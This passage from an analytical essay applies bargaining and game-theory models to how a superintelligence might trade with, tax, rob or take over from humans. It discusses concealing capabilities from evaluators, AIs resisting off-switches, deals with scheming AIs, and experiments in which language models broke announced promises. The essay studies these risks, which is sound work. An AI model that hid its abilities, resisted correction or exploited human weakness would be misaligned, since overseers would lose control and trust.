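The kind of project also matters. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, found that inequality can raise a group's total payoff when returns grow steadily with contributions, but lowers it when the group gets nothing until contributions reach a threshold. A similar experiment, *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations*, suggests a reason. Some people think everyone should give the same amount, while others think everyone should give the same share of their wealth, and a group with unequal wealth can't do both.

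In all these games, the rules allowed the richer player to decline to share but not to take the poorer player's tokens, and the poorer player always received new tokens in the next round.

### Turn-taking against hoarding

Christopher Santos-Lang has used tournaments like Axelrod's to argue that advanced AIs would not hoard resources. In his games, programs compete to divide scarce resources, and the clear winner was a turn-taking strategy too complicated for people to follow without a computer. Programs that tried to hoard did badly against skilled turn-takers. In his post *Down with the Old orthogonality thesis, up with the New*, he argues that this refutes Bostrom's claim that acquiring resources is a useful aim for almost any agent, and he challenges Bostrom to describe a hoarding strategy that would win.

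A reader replied that the players were all alike. Someone born smart, strong and Pharaoh of Egypt could hoard successfully against any coalition of turn-takers, and so might the strongest AI. This objection looks decisive for a superintelligence, because hoarding backfires when others can make the hoarder worse off, and the tournaments gave every player that ability. The reruns of Axelrod's tournaments also show how much a winner's success can depend on the strategies it plays against. And a turn-taker that wins a contest over resources does so by getting more of them, which fits Bostrom's claim quite well.

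Santos-Lang thinks people could get as large a share as anyone else by letting computers tell them when to take their turns, as chess players might follow the advice of a chess program. They would have to give up their autonomy to do this, and he thinks those who refuse are the ones in danger. So even on his account, humans who cooperated successfully might be well off but have little say in their future.

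### If cooperation paid more than domination

Everything so far assumes that *T* is larger than *R*, so that defecting against a cooperator yields more in a single round than cooperating. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) suggests that humans could give a highly capable AI reasons to cooperate by offering it surprise, creativity and other distinctively human qualities. If the AI valued these enough, mutual cooperation might be worth more to it than domination.

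Suppose the payoff for mutual cooperation were 6 and the other payoffs stayed at 5, 1 and 0. Cooperating would then be the best reply to a cooperator even in a single round, without patience or punishment. Mutual defection would still be an equilibrium, because a lone cooperator gets 0. Each side would cooperate only if it thought the other was at least 50 percent likely to do the same, so cooperation would depend more on trust than on leverage.

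Mossakowski and Grass also propose alternatives to the usual idea of equilibrium, including the Berge equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best one for the other player. Mutual cooperation is a Berge equilibrium in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, since neither player could raise the other's payoff above 3 by defecting. But an agent that is indifferent to the other player's payoff has no reason to choose this way.

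The payoffs themselves would favour cooperation only if a superintelligence wanted something from humans that it couldn't get by forcing, copying or simulating them, and wanted it more than anything it could do with the resources humans use. Human creativity might qualify if the superintelligence cared that surprising ideas came from free people. If it only wanted new ideas, it could probably produce better ones itself.

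## Would a self-interested superintelligence trade with humans, tax them or rob them?

In most repeated games, a player can refuse to share but can't take what the other player has. The economist Henry Thompson allows taking in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*. His indifferent superintelligence wants paperclips and needs zinc to make them, but humans own the zinc, so it can either pay for it or take it. Thompson weakens the humans' position over four settings and argues that they face the worst outcome only if they can't punish the AI or leave, and the AI cares little about the future.

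### When humans can punish the AI or leave

At the start, humans still have a government that can hurt the AI. The AI moves first and either trades or steals. If it steals, humans can accept the loss, or they can spend resources to recover the zinc and punish the AI, for instance by fining it, capping its electricity or cutting off its internet access.

Thompson ranks the payoffs without giving numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI gets 6 by trading, 10 by stealing unpunished and −5 by stealing and being punished. If humans lose 8 from the theft and would lose 3 by imposing a sanction, they will impose it, and the AI trades because it expects them to. If they would lose 12 by imposing the sanction, they won't impose it, and the AI steals.

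Humans would therefore tolerate some thefts, just as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much. An AI that understood this could steal the zinc in small amounts, keeping the harm from each theft below 3. To stop it, humans would have to punish thefts that were not worth punishing individually.

Thompson next makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it equally strong rivals nearby. The game now repeats forever, and the AI can also skim, taking some of the zinc but leaving enough that people stay. If it takes everything, people permanently move part of their production to a rival's territory. A patient AI skims, because robbery would reduce its later income.

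Moving to a rival AI helps people only if the rival takes less from them. Thompson suggests that it might want less zinc or be more benevolent, but if the rivals are all alike, or have agreed not to compete, people gain nothing by moving. People can also take their skills and tools with them but not ore, land or sunlight, and an AI that mainly wanted those might be glad if they left.

### Why a single ruler would tax

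In Thompson's third setting, one AI rules and nobody can leave. Humans have no choices to make in this game, and the AI decides in each period whether to trade, tax or steal. Write *E* for what it earns per period by trading and *T* for what it earns by taxing. Robbery brings in *S* in the first period but only *s* in each later one, because people who have lost everything have less reason to produce. (These letters don't mean what they meant in the prisoner's dilemma.) Thompson assumes that

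*S* > *T* > *s* > *E*

Taxing forever is worth *T* / (1 − δ), and robbing is worth *S* + δ*s* / (1 − δ). The AI therefore taxes when

*T* / (1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s* / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives *T* ≥ (1 − δ)*S* + δ*s*, which rearranges to

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The right side is what the AI gives up today by taxing instead of robbing. The left side is the discounted fall in income that follows a robbery. If *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2, the AI taxes when its δ is at least 0.5. With a δ of 0.9, taxing is worth 60 and robbing 28.

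The same inequality determines whether an AI with rivals skims, and it has the same form as the patience threshold for permanent retaliation. But here output falls even if nobody tries to punish the ruler.

The AI never trades in this setting, since *T* is always larger than *E*, but the model does predict that it will show restraint. Thompson compares the AI to a rational autocrat, and he accepts that the same reasoning describes a rational slave-owner, who provides food, healthcare and education as long as these raise output. Humans would survive, but they could be much poorer than before AI and would have no say in how the AI treated them.

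### What the ranking takes for granted

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because a digital agent has no natural lifespan. Patience protects humans only if *T* is larger than *s*, what the AI gets after the robbery. Thompson includes in *s* only what robbed humans go on producing, but an AI that had seized their land, energy and matter could also use those resources with its own machines, which would add to *s*. The table keeps *S* at 10 and *T* at 6 and changes only *s*.

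| Yield in each period after robbery (*s*) | Lowest δ at which the AI taxes | Value of taxing at δ = 0.99 | Value of robbing at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, because robbed people produce little | 0.5 | 600 | 208 |
| 5, because they still produce a good deal | 0.8 | 600 | 505 |
| 7, because machines use the resources better than people did | None | 600 | 703 |
| 10, because robbery does not reduce output | None | 600 | 1,000 |

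If machines would yield 7, more than the taxpayers do, a self-interested superintelligence would gain by replacing the taxpayers, however patient it is. The same was true of the trading partner who yielded less than its seized resources would. People in this position could lose the land and energy they live on.

Humans might survive in the last case, but as forced laborers. If they worked just as hard after losing everything, perhaps because the AI could force them to, the AI would rob them in every period and keep them alive to rob them again.

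In a footnote, Thompson defends the value of human taxpayers by appealing to comparative advantage, as Smith did for human jobs. But humans also use land and energy, and Thompson doesn't compare the zinc they make with what the AI could do with those resources. To a superintelligence that could turn Earth's sunlight into computing, the resources would probably be worth far more than the zinc. Mohseni treats the relationship as a bargain and reaches the opposite conclusion from Thompson.

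Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that wants nothing humans own. It would have little reason to steal from them, but it might still do them great harm, for instance through pollution. He suggests that humans could bribe it to stop, and that the worse the harm, the harder they would try to find a way to pay. But an AI that has no use for what humans own won't accept it as payment.

### Olson's stationary bandit

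Thompson takes the idea of the self-interested ruler from Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). Roving bandits take all they can and move on, so their victims have little reason to produce anything worth stealing. A bandit who settles down and keeps other bandits out can collect more over time by taking only part of what people make. He also gains by keeping order, since people at peace produce more for him to tax.

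Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who had defeated a roving bandit called White Wolf. It's a poor example because White Wolf was defeated before Feng became a warlord, and Feng never held one territory for long. Olson's broader evidence is more persuasive. From the early days of settled farming until about the French Revolution, most people lived under autocrats who taxed them heavily, and civilization still advanced.

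But a ruler of this kind takes as much as he can without reducing his own revenue. Suppose people would produce 100 if nobody taxed them, and each percentage point of tax reduces output by 1. A tax of 50 percent raises 25 and leaves people with 25, a quarter of what they could have produced. A tax of 60 percent raises only 24, so the ruler stops at 50 percent. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. A rancher may also sell the herd if the land would earn more growing wheat.

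The restraint also depends on how long the ruler expects to benefit from it. If he thinks only about the next year, he gains by seizing anything worth more than the tax it would yield that year. Olson thinks monarchs and dictators have confiscated property, left debts unpaid and debased their coinage almost too many times to count, and he finds no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who consistently respected property and contracts.

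A superintelligence could live for billions of years, but if it expected machines to replace humans within ten years, it would benefit from keeping them productive only until then. Thompson suggests that the AI might promise to limit its taxes so that people would produce more. But Olson argues that nobody can fully trust an autocrat's promise, because no court or rival power can enforce it.

Olson argues that hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to subjugate one another, since captives didn't produce enough beyond their own needs to justify guarding them. Settled farming changed that by creating a surplus that rulers could take. A superintelligence would want human subjects only if they produced a surplus and were a better use of the resources than machines.

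Olson's account of democracy also suggests that humans would not keep a say in their future under a much stronger AI. An autocrat's self-interest can lead him to keep his subjects alive and working, but it gives him no reason to share power with them. In Olson's theory, groups share power only when there is a stalemate. England's Parliament gained lasting power after 1689 because none of the groups that had overthrown the king was strong enough to rule alone, and they had more to gain by sharing power than by fighting on. Humans could not maintain such a stalemate against a much stronger AI.

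### Paying in advance

In Thompson's last setting, the AI has one chance to take from humans and no interest in what they produce later. Humans first choose whether to make a surplus to sell or just enough to live on. If they make a surplus, the AI takes it. If they don't, the AI has little to steal, but it can pay now for zinc that humans promise to make later.

Suppose the AI's payoff would be 6 from the deal, 3 from ignoring humans and 1 from robbing them. Because the zinc arrives after a delay, the AI multiplies the 6 by a discount factor, β. It pays in advance if 6β is at least 3, so β must be at least 0.5. Humans keep their promise because the AI would otherwise come back and take what it can.

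Thompson calls this the bleakest of his scenarios, yet a patient AI pays humans for everything they make, which it never does when it rules them. Humans do better here because they can choose how much to produce, a choice Thompson doesn't give them under the single ruler. If the ruler's subjects could refuse together to produce a surplus, they might also win better terms. If the AI in the bleakest scenario could force people to work, it wouldn't have to pay them.

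The idea comes from trade in west central Africa in the late nineteenth century. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson, 2007) used reports by about 20 European travelers to study the trade between inland villages and the caravans that took their goods toward the coast. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people. The caravan traders controlled the supply of guns and could leave with whatever they stole, while the villagers stayed in one place and had no good way to punish them. A boycott wouldn't have stopped robbers from coming back.

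The traders wanted ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. Villagers left these uncollected until a trader had paid for them, usually with things like cloth, alcohol and tobacco. The villagers used up the payment before he could take it back. He might then wait months or years for his goods, and meanwhile he wanted the people who owed them to stay alive and well. By the end of the century, legal exports from the remote interior were worth nearly $4 million a year in Angola alone.

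The wide gap in fighting strength between caravans and villagers didn't prevent trade. Some villagers got good terms, and one traveler complained that people with plenty of cloth refused to sell to him or asked more than he could pay. Leeson thinks competition between caravans helped villagers get these terms. A caravan with a monopoly could have offered them barely more than they got from subsistence living, and a superintelligence without rivals could presumably do the same to humans.

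Paying in advance didn't protect people the traders wanted as slaves, because the traders could seize them at once. Such credit rarely appears in records from the first half of the nineteenth century, when slaves were a more important part of the trade. It appears often in records from after the abolition of the Angolan slave trade in 1836 and of slavery in 1858. Even then, when one chief couldn't repay a trader, the trader took ten men and ten goats. Villages that held their wealth in people and livestock demanded tribute from peaceful traders, which helped cover their losses to traders who robbed them.

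The land, sunlight and matter that a superintelligence might want from humans already exist, as the slaves and livestock did, so it could take them by force. Force can sometimes secure future output too. From the 1890s, agents of the Congo Free State took hostages to make villagers collect wild rubber, one of the goods that Leeson's villagers had protected by leaving them in the forest.

### Treaties and wars in North America

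Olson's rulers needed their subjects and Leeson's traders needed the villagers, but American settlers mostly wanted land, which they could farm themselves. In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) asked why settlers and Native Americans at first resolved most land disputes by treaty but later fought over land. According to The American Conservative, they concluded that each side weighed the losses from fighting against the difficulty of negotiating. Better weapons on one side made violence more likely, while clear and recognized land rights made it easier to reach an agreement.

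Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes John Tierney's summary of a count of treaties and battles. Treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Over the next 30 years there were more battles than treaties, and after the army expanded in the Civil War, the number of battles rose sharply and treaties ceased.

The army also changed who paid for the fighting. Earlier settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. According to the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, a standing army let settlers pass the cost of seizing land on to everyone else. Even so, payments for Native American land were substantial, reaching some $800 million by the twentieth century.

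Thompson cites Anderson and McChesney among many economists who have shown that cooperation can survive without a state to enforce it. Anderson and McChesney's counts support this for the early decades, but also show that cooperation broke down as one side became much stronger.

Treaties were getting worse for Native Americans well before battles became more common than treaties. In *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, Spirling (2014) describes using a computer to compare the language of about 600 treaties from 1784 to 1911 and rank them by harshness. The terms became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger. In 1871, Congress took away the president's power to make these treaties, but this made little difference to the terms. Anyone who judged the relationship in the 1820s and 1830s by the number of peaceful agreements would have missed how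 much worse those agreements were getting.

Force also affected the land purchases. *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) uses the treaties to test a theory of force in negotiation, and concludes that the government used its military strength to pay less for land. *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020) adds this use of force to the choice between raiding and trading. In the model, settlers first choose how much violence to use, and Native Americans choose how strongly to resist. The settlers then offer a price for the land, and a refusal leads to war. Settlers use violence before they bargain because it lowers the price.

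Thompson's AI can trade, tax or steal, but it can't harm humans to get better terms from them. A superintelligence that did harm them this way could still sign contracts and pay what it owed, so trading with humans would not show that it was treating them well.

As the gap in power changed, settlers also came to want much more land, because their population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. Carlos, Feir and Redish report in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy* that only 651 of at least 7,600 Native Americans in Michigan moved west when the government pressed them to leave. Native Americans there probably resisted more successfully than those in places like Georgia because settlers had less use for their land.

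In Thompson's model, people can protect themselves by leaving, because an AI that drives them out loses part of its income. Settlers in Georgia stood to lose no such income if the Cherokee left. The Cherokee had productive farms, and prospectors found gold on part of their territory. The settlers wanted them to leave, and in 1830 Congress voted money to move Native Americans west of the Mississippi.

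## What happens when the stronger side no longer needs the weaker?

Mohseni uses a bargaining model to work out what happens to humans as AI comes to need them as little as Georgia's settlers needed the Cherokee. He distinguishes two benchmarks. The no-interaction baseline is what each party would have if the other didn't exist, and the disagreement point is what each gets if bargaining fails. A rational party turns down any deal worse than its disagreement point, but it may have to accept one worse than its baseline. For example, a shopkeeper who pays a gang not to burn down her shop is better off than if she refused, but worse off than if the gang didn't exist.

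Biologists call a relationship a mutualism when both parties are better off than they would be without interacting. For humans, Mohseni takes that baseline to be their welfare just before AI. His model therefore deals with whether humans stay as well off as they were, and much less with whether they survive.

### The parts of the model

Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI is fully productive only if humans get enough to keep working and maintain their institutions and infrastructure.

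| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| κ | The AI's capability: how much of its goal it achieves with each unit of resources |
| θ | The AI's independence: the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without humans |
| γ | The loss humans can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of its full output |
| α | The AI's care for humans: the weight it gives their welfare, from 0 (none) to 1 (it wants nothing else) |
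| *s* | The productivity of resources in human hands, which was 1 before AI |
| *x*ₕ | The share of resources that leaves humans as well off as before AI |

Mohseni sets human welfare at 1 − *e*^(−*sx*), where *x* is the share of resources humans get and *s* is how productive those resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and *s* was 1, so their welfare was 1 − 1/*e*, or about 0.63. They reach the same level when *sx* equals 1, so the share they need, *x*ₕ, is 1/*s*. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, humans need only a tenth of them to live as well as before.

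### The most an uncaring AI would give

Suppose first that α is zero. If the AI works with humans and leaves them a share *x*, it achieves κ(1 − *x*). If it does without them, it keeps all the resources but achieves only κθ. It gains from a deal only when

κ(1 − *x*) > κθ, which means *x* < 1 − θ

Humans can therefore be better off than before only if *x*ₕ < 1 − θ. The AI's capability cancels out because a more capable AI gains proportionally more both from working with humans and from working alone.

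If humans can also damage the AI when talks fail, it gets only κθ − κγ without a deal, and the condition becomes

*x*ₕ < 1 − θ + γ

In the examples below, *s* is 10, so humans need 10 percent of the resources.

| Independence (θ) | Damage humans can do (γ) | Most the AI would give | Enough for humans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0 | 5% | No |
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 13% | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.008 | 5.8% | No |
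| 1 | 0 | Nothing | No |

Between the third and fourth rows, the AI becomes ten times as capable while the damage humans can do stays the same. That damage is now a tenth as large relative to what the AI produces, so the threat of it no longer protects them. If the AI doesn't need humans at all, γ has to exceed *x*ₕ by itself. Mohseni doesn't count that case as mutualism, since the AI would be better off if humans didn't exist.

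Two common replies, competition between AIs and comparative advantage, don't change the limit on the human share. Competition for human partners can push that share up to 1 − θ, but no higher, because no AI will bid more than human cooperation is worth to it. Comparative advantage means only that θ is below 1, and what humans add could still be worth less than the resources they use.

Keeping humans takes few resources, which helps them here because a smaller *x*ₕ requires less leverage. If humans needed only a billionth of the resources, they could keep that share by threatening slightly more than a billionth of the AI's output. A one-in-a-billion chance of ruining a patient AI in a fight would be about that large a threat. But leaving humans alone also carries risks for the AI, so the threat works only if fighting them is more dangerous than living with them. If humans had no leverage at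 all, the AI would not give them even a billionth.

### Needed, but worse off than before

Even if a deal that would leave humans better off is possible, they may not get it. Mohseni uses a standard solution from bargaining theory, which picks the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without a deal. He weights this product by bargaining power, which represents advantages like patience and speed.

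Suppose the AI would lose half its productivity without humans, and has to leave them 5 percent of the resources to keep them working. Humans would lose half their pre-AI welfare if talks failed, and *s* is still 10. The AI would accept any deal that gave humans less than 50 percent of the resources. The model gives these results for different levels of bargaining power, with pre-AI human welfare set at 100.

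| Weight of the AI's bargaining power | Share humans get | Human welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (equal power) | 18% | 132 |
| 0.9 | 7.7% | 85 |
| Close to 1 | 5% | 62 |

The AI needs humans equally in all three rows. If it is a strong bargainer, it gives them only enough to keep them working or to match what they would have after a conflict, whichever is more. It has no reason to restore what they had before AI.

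Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of values. With an uncaring AI, a deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62 percent of them, but humans got one in only 37 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and aren't forecasts, but they show how much bargaining power can matter. In his hypothetical example of the transition, humans become worse off than they were before when the AI can produce only about a third of its output alone. A deal that would prevent this remains possible until the AI can produce two thirds alone.

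The humans whom AI depends on might do much better than the rest. But if several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff. In another of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of people control something the AI can't get elsewhere. They stay better off than before until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI cares about nobody. When θ is only 0.5, everyone else needs the AI to have an α of 0.81 to be better off. This gap comes from his assumption that the majority bargains from a weaker position and has more to lose in a conflict, which seems realistic for people who control nothing the AI wants.

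### How much care would be enough

Once θ reaches 1 and humans can do no damage, only the AI's care for them can lead it to give them anything. Giving them a little more costs the AI (1 − α)κ per unit of resources. It also raises human welfare by *se*^(−*sx*) per unit, which the AI values at α times that amount. At *x*ₕ the exponent is −1, so an AI with all the bargaining power goes on giving beyond that point only if

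α*s*/*e* > (1 − α)κ

The least care that is enough is therefore κ / (κ + *s*/*e*).

| Capability (κ) | Human productivity (*s*) | Share humans need | Care required (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 0.73 |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10% | 0.996 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.03 |

In the first three rows, the AI keeps finding better uses for resources while humans keep needing the same share, so the required care approaches 1. If human productivity rises as fast as the AI's capability, the required care stays at 0.73. If human productivity rises much faster, very little care is enough. Better bargaining by humans wouldn't change the first three rows much, because however much bargaining power humans had, the AI's care would have to be above 0.61 in the first row and 0.99 in the third.

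A requirement of 0.996 sounds far stricter than Christiano's view that an AI need only care about humans slightly more than a billionth as much as about everything it could own. Much of the difference comes from units. Human welfare in the model never exceeds 1, while an AI with a κ of 1,000 could achieve 1,000 units of its own goal. If humans need a tenth of that, the AI will give it up only if it values restoring their old welfare at more than 100 units, which takes an α above 0.99. This means it must care about humans just over a tenth as much as about everything it could achieve. This is Christiano's test, but with humans needing a much larger share. Mohseni warns that a particular value of α means nothing until someone has chosen the units.

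Gaining more resources doesn't reduce how much the AI must care about humans to spare Earth, either. Suppose the AI expands into space and has ten times as much of everything. Humans now need a tenth of their former share, but each percentage point is worth ten times as much to the AI. In the formula, κ and *s* both rise tenfold, so the required level of care stays the same. An AI that cared too little about humans to spare Earth when it had only Earth would still be unwilling to spare it after acquiring a galaxy, unless its concern also grew.

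An AI may have to care more about humans to let them keep a say in the future than to keep them well off. In an extension of the model, humans also value the power to correct the AI, and no amount of wealth makes up for losing all of it. The AI's goal is limited, so its growing capability no longer matters. The more likely human oversight is to correct the AI, the more the AI has to care about humans, measured by α, to accept that oversight. Suppose humans give control half the weight in their welfare and the AI's goal is fully achieved. If oversight would correct the AI 10 percent of the time, an AI with all the bargaining power accepts it when α is at least 0.17. If oversight would correct it 90 percent of the time, α has to be at least 0.64.

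### How far the assumptions hold

The model assumes that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. For now AI relies on human labor, and new tasks for humans might keep appearing. But independence doesn't have to be total to matter. If human work is worth only the computing it saves, Bostrom's figures imply that AI's remaining dependence on humans, 1 − θ, would eventually be about 560,000 times smaller than the share humans need to keep their sunlight.

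The claim that the AI's care must approach 1 also depends on its goals being insatiable, meaning that more resources always advance them. Mohseni reran his calculations with a goal whose total value doesn't grow with capability. In the runs where humans were in the weakest position, the median required α fell from 0.98 to 0.51, and no run required 0.9 or more. Such a goal makes the AI easier to satisfy but still gives an uncaring AI no reason to leave humans anything it could use.

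The choice of baseline makes the result less alarming than it may sound. An AI that gives humans 5 percent of the resources when they need 10 has ended the mutualism, yet everyone might survive. Humans also lose nothing if an independent AI has no use for what they own and leaves them alone. Mohseni accepts this, but replies that an AI with insatiable goals would want those resources and could outbid humans for land and energy without a war. His reply seems right if the AI can't get enough elsewhere, or if it wants everything. The reply is weaker for an AI with modest needs, and the model can't be used to estimate how likely such an AI is.

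An AI may also become less caring than its makers made it. Mohseni finds that in a population of competing AIs, less caring ones spread unless sanctions disadvantage them at least as much as caring disadvantages the others.

### Why a rising power cannot bind itself

Humans have much more leverage now than they would have over a superintelligence, so they might try to settle the terms of cooperation in advance. They could let an AI grow stronger in return for a fixed share of whatever it gains. The deal would work only if the AI kept to it after humans could no longer enforce it.

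Political scientists call this a commitment problem and use it to explain why states fight wars that leave both sides poorer. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) builds on a model by James Fearon in which one side expects to grow stronger. Suppose humans and an AI divide resources worth 1 each year, and both have a discount factor of 0.9, so the whole future is worth 10. A war would destroy 20 percent of the resources for good and give the winner the rest. Humans have an 80 percent chance of winning a war this year, but only 10 percent from next year on.

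| Outcome | Value to humans | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Humans get 70 percent every year | 7 | 3 |
| Peace this year, new terms from next year | At most 3.5 | At least 6.5 |

Both sides prefer the 70 percent deal to war. But from next year the AI could expect 0.72 a year from fighting, so it won't settle for the 0.3 it promised to accept. Humans can foresee this, so they attack now. The AI loses 1.4 because it can't make its promise binding, even if it made the promise sincerely.

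Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts in a single period by more than the two sides save by avoiding war. In this example, if both sides are very patient, a one-time fall of more than 25 percentage points in the humans' chance of winning is enough. Slower changes may not cause a war. In another of Fearon's models, each piece of territory that one side gives up makes the other side stronger. If strength changes smoothly, the weaker side keeps giving way and never fights, because each new demand leaves it just as well off as fighting would. Humans who handed over power stations and chip factories one at a time could lose nearly everything in the same way, even though peace would be the sensible choice at every step.

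In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies these ideas to humans and AIs of roughly human ability. He expects unusually fast shifts in power, because more computing can produce sudden new abilities and AIs may improve themselves. Some disputes would be especially hard to settle because any compromise would itself shift power. For example, an AI would lose power by accepting an off-switch, as humans would by letting it improve itself. Goldstein proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities. He excludes AIs vastly stronger than humans, because they would lose almost nothing by fighting us, and compares such a conflict to people stepping on anthills. In his account, the danger of war is greatest while each side can still hurt the other.

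In Mohseni's version, humans can stop the AI's development before it becomes independent. They do so whenever they expect the later bargain to be worse than the present one, even if both sides would prefer some deal under which development continued. In one example, these wasteful stops occur in 65 percent of the possible later situations when the AI doesn't care about humans, and in 86 percent when α, which measures how much it cares, is 0.8. The rate rises because a moderately caring AI gives humans a better deal at the start, so they have more to lose, but it doesn't care enough to keep the deal going later. The wasteful stops disappear only when α passes about 0.995.

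Humans also have to know when to stop. If they would halt any AI just because they found it to be highly capable, a capable AI can do better by hiding its ability. Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the AI, and evaluators catch 60 percent of those that hide. Hiding is then worth 4 on average, so the AI hides if the drawbacks of doing so add up to less than 4. The same is true of well-meaning AIs that value continuing, so concealment isn't evidence of bad intentions.

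### Would an AI keep its word?

An AI that valued keeping promises for its own sake could avoid the commitment problem. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would have this value. They think human honor arose because a good reputation was usually useful, and a general distaste for cheating was easier to evolve than the ability to calculate when cheating was safe. AI training would probably produce other shortcuts. Even among people, honor often fails when one side becomes much stronger. The East India Company helped Mir Jafar, the commander of Bengal's forces, become the province's ruler, and soon afterward it effectively ruled Bengal itself.

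They accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honorable people. But they think the superintelligence such an AI might become would be a different agent, and point out that most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. This part of their case is a prediction about training that nobody has yet been able to test on a superintelligence.

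Their point about verification doesn't depend on that prediction. Suppose a working car is worth $10,000 to you, a broken one is worth nothing, and the seller asks for $8,000. Buying makes sense only if you think the car is at least 80 percent likely to work. If you can't tell honest sellers from dishonest ones, the honest ones can lose the sale too. Humans would be in the buyer's position if they couldn't tell whether an AI would keep its commitment as it grew stronger. If the AI offered them tools for checking, they would have to trust the tools.

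Agents that can inspect each other's reasoning can avoid this problem. Researchers at MIRI designed a program called FairBot, which reads the other player's code and cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma only if it can prove that the other player will cooperate with it. They proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even when their code is quite different. Two superintelligences might do something similar. To do the same with a young AI, humans would have to predict what it would turn into and what it would then decide, and at present they can't.

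Experiments suggest that existing models don't yet reliably do what they say they will. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned nine language models a public announcement of their next move in a one-off game, then let them choose the move. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6 percent of cases, and most models rarely acknowledged in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. One weakness of the study is that the models hadn't made these promises themselves.

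In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three models played in groups of five for ten rounds. They wrote private plans, then made their own announcements. Claude Opus 4.6 kept its word every time in a game that paid everyone according to the group's lowest effort. Llama 4 Maverick broke its word 98.6 percent of the time in a game about whether to visit a bar that might be crowded. Where models broke their word most often, over 90 percent of the breaches were already in their private plans. Some breaches left everyone better off. When Llama agents shared a restaurant bill, they announced expensive meals and then nearly always ordered cheap ones. Breaking these promises carried no penalty, so the experiments are weak evidence of how an AI would act if it had a good deal to lose by breaking its word.

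### Deals with AIs that are still weak

Deals may work better if humans are the ones who pay later. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes offers to AIs that secretly pursue their own goals but have less than a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control over the future. Such an AI would soon be obsolete, and its successors might not share its goals. It could reveal that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research or point out security holes. In return, humans would put money into a foundation that served the AI's interests, and release most of the money once they could check that the AI had kept its side of the deal.

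This kind of deal reverses the commitment problem, because the AI does its part while it is weak and has to trust humans to reward it. That is why Redwood Research wants AI companies to build a record of keeping promises to AIs. The reward depends on humans staying in control, so the AI has a reason to help them keep it. An AI that already had a good chance of taking over, and always wanted more resources, would probably ignore such an offer.

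*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a later LessWrong post, is more concerned about promises from the AI that humans can't check for years, such as a promise not to seize power. It favors exchanges that both sides can complete quickly, like paying for evidence of misalignment. It also doubts that a company could offer a share of the distant future, since that isn't the company's to give. If AI advances very fast, there may be little time for any deals. A developer might have no need to pay one model because it is so well controlled, then find the next so powerful that even $100 billion wouldn't persuade it to make a deal.

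## Could laws or norms among AIs protect humans?

Humans who had nothing to offer a superintelligence, and no way to hurt it, would be at its mercy if it ruled alone. They might be safer if there were several superintelligences, because these could hurt one another and so might enforce a rule against harming humans. Philosophers have long disputed whether self-interested agents would keep a rule that protects those who give nothing back.

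### Gentle usage without justice

In 1751 David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us, so weak in body and mind that they could never make us "feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought we would be obliged to treat them gently out of humanity, but we would owe them no justice, and they could own nothing against our wishes. Annette Baier notes in *Hume on Resentment* that he would not call our dealings with them society, because society "supposes a degree of equality".

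Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, explains why Hume separated the duty of justice from the duty of gentleness. For Hume, justice meant the rules of property, exchange and promises, which people first adopt because each of them gains when everyone keeps them. Gentleness comes from sympathy, like a father's care for his children. An indifferent AI dealing with powerless humans would have neither mutual gain nor sympathy to motivate it. Even sympathy may not be enough. Hume wrote that Europeans in the Americas had been tempted to think of the native peoples as similarly powerless creatures, and had thrown off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity".

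David Gauthier reached a similar limit in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which derives morality from bargains that benefit everyone who makes them. He accepted that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

### How the strong could protect the weak

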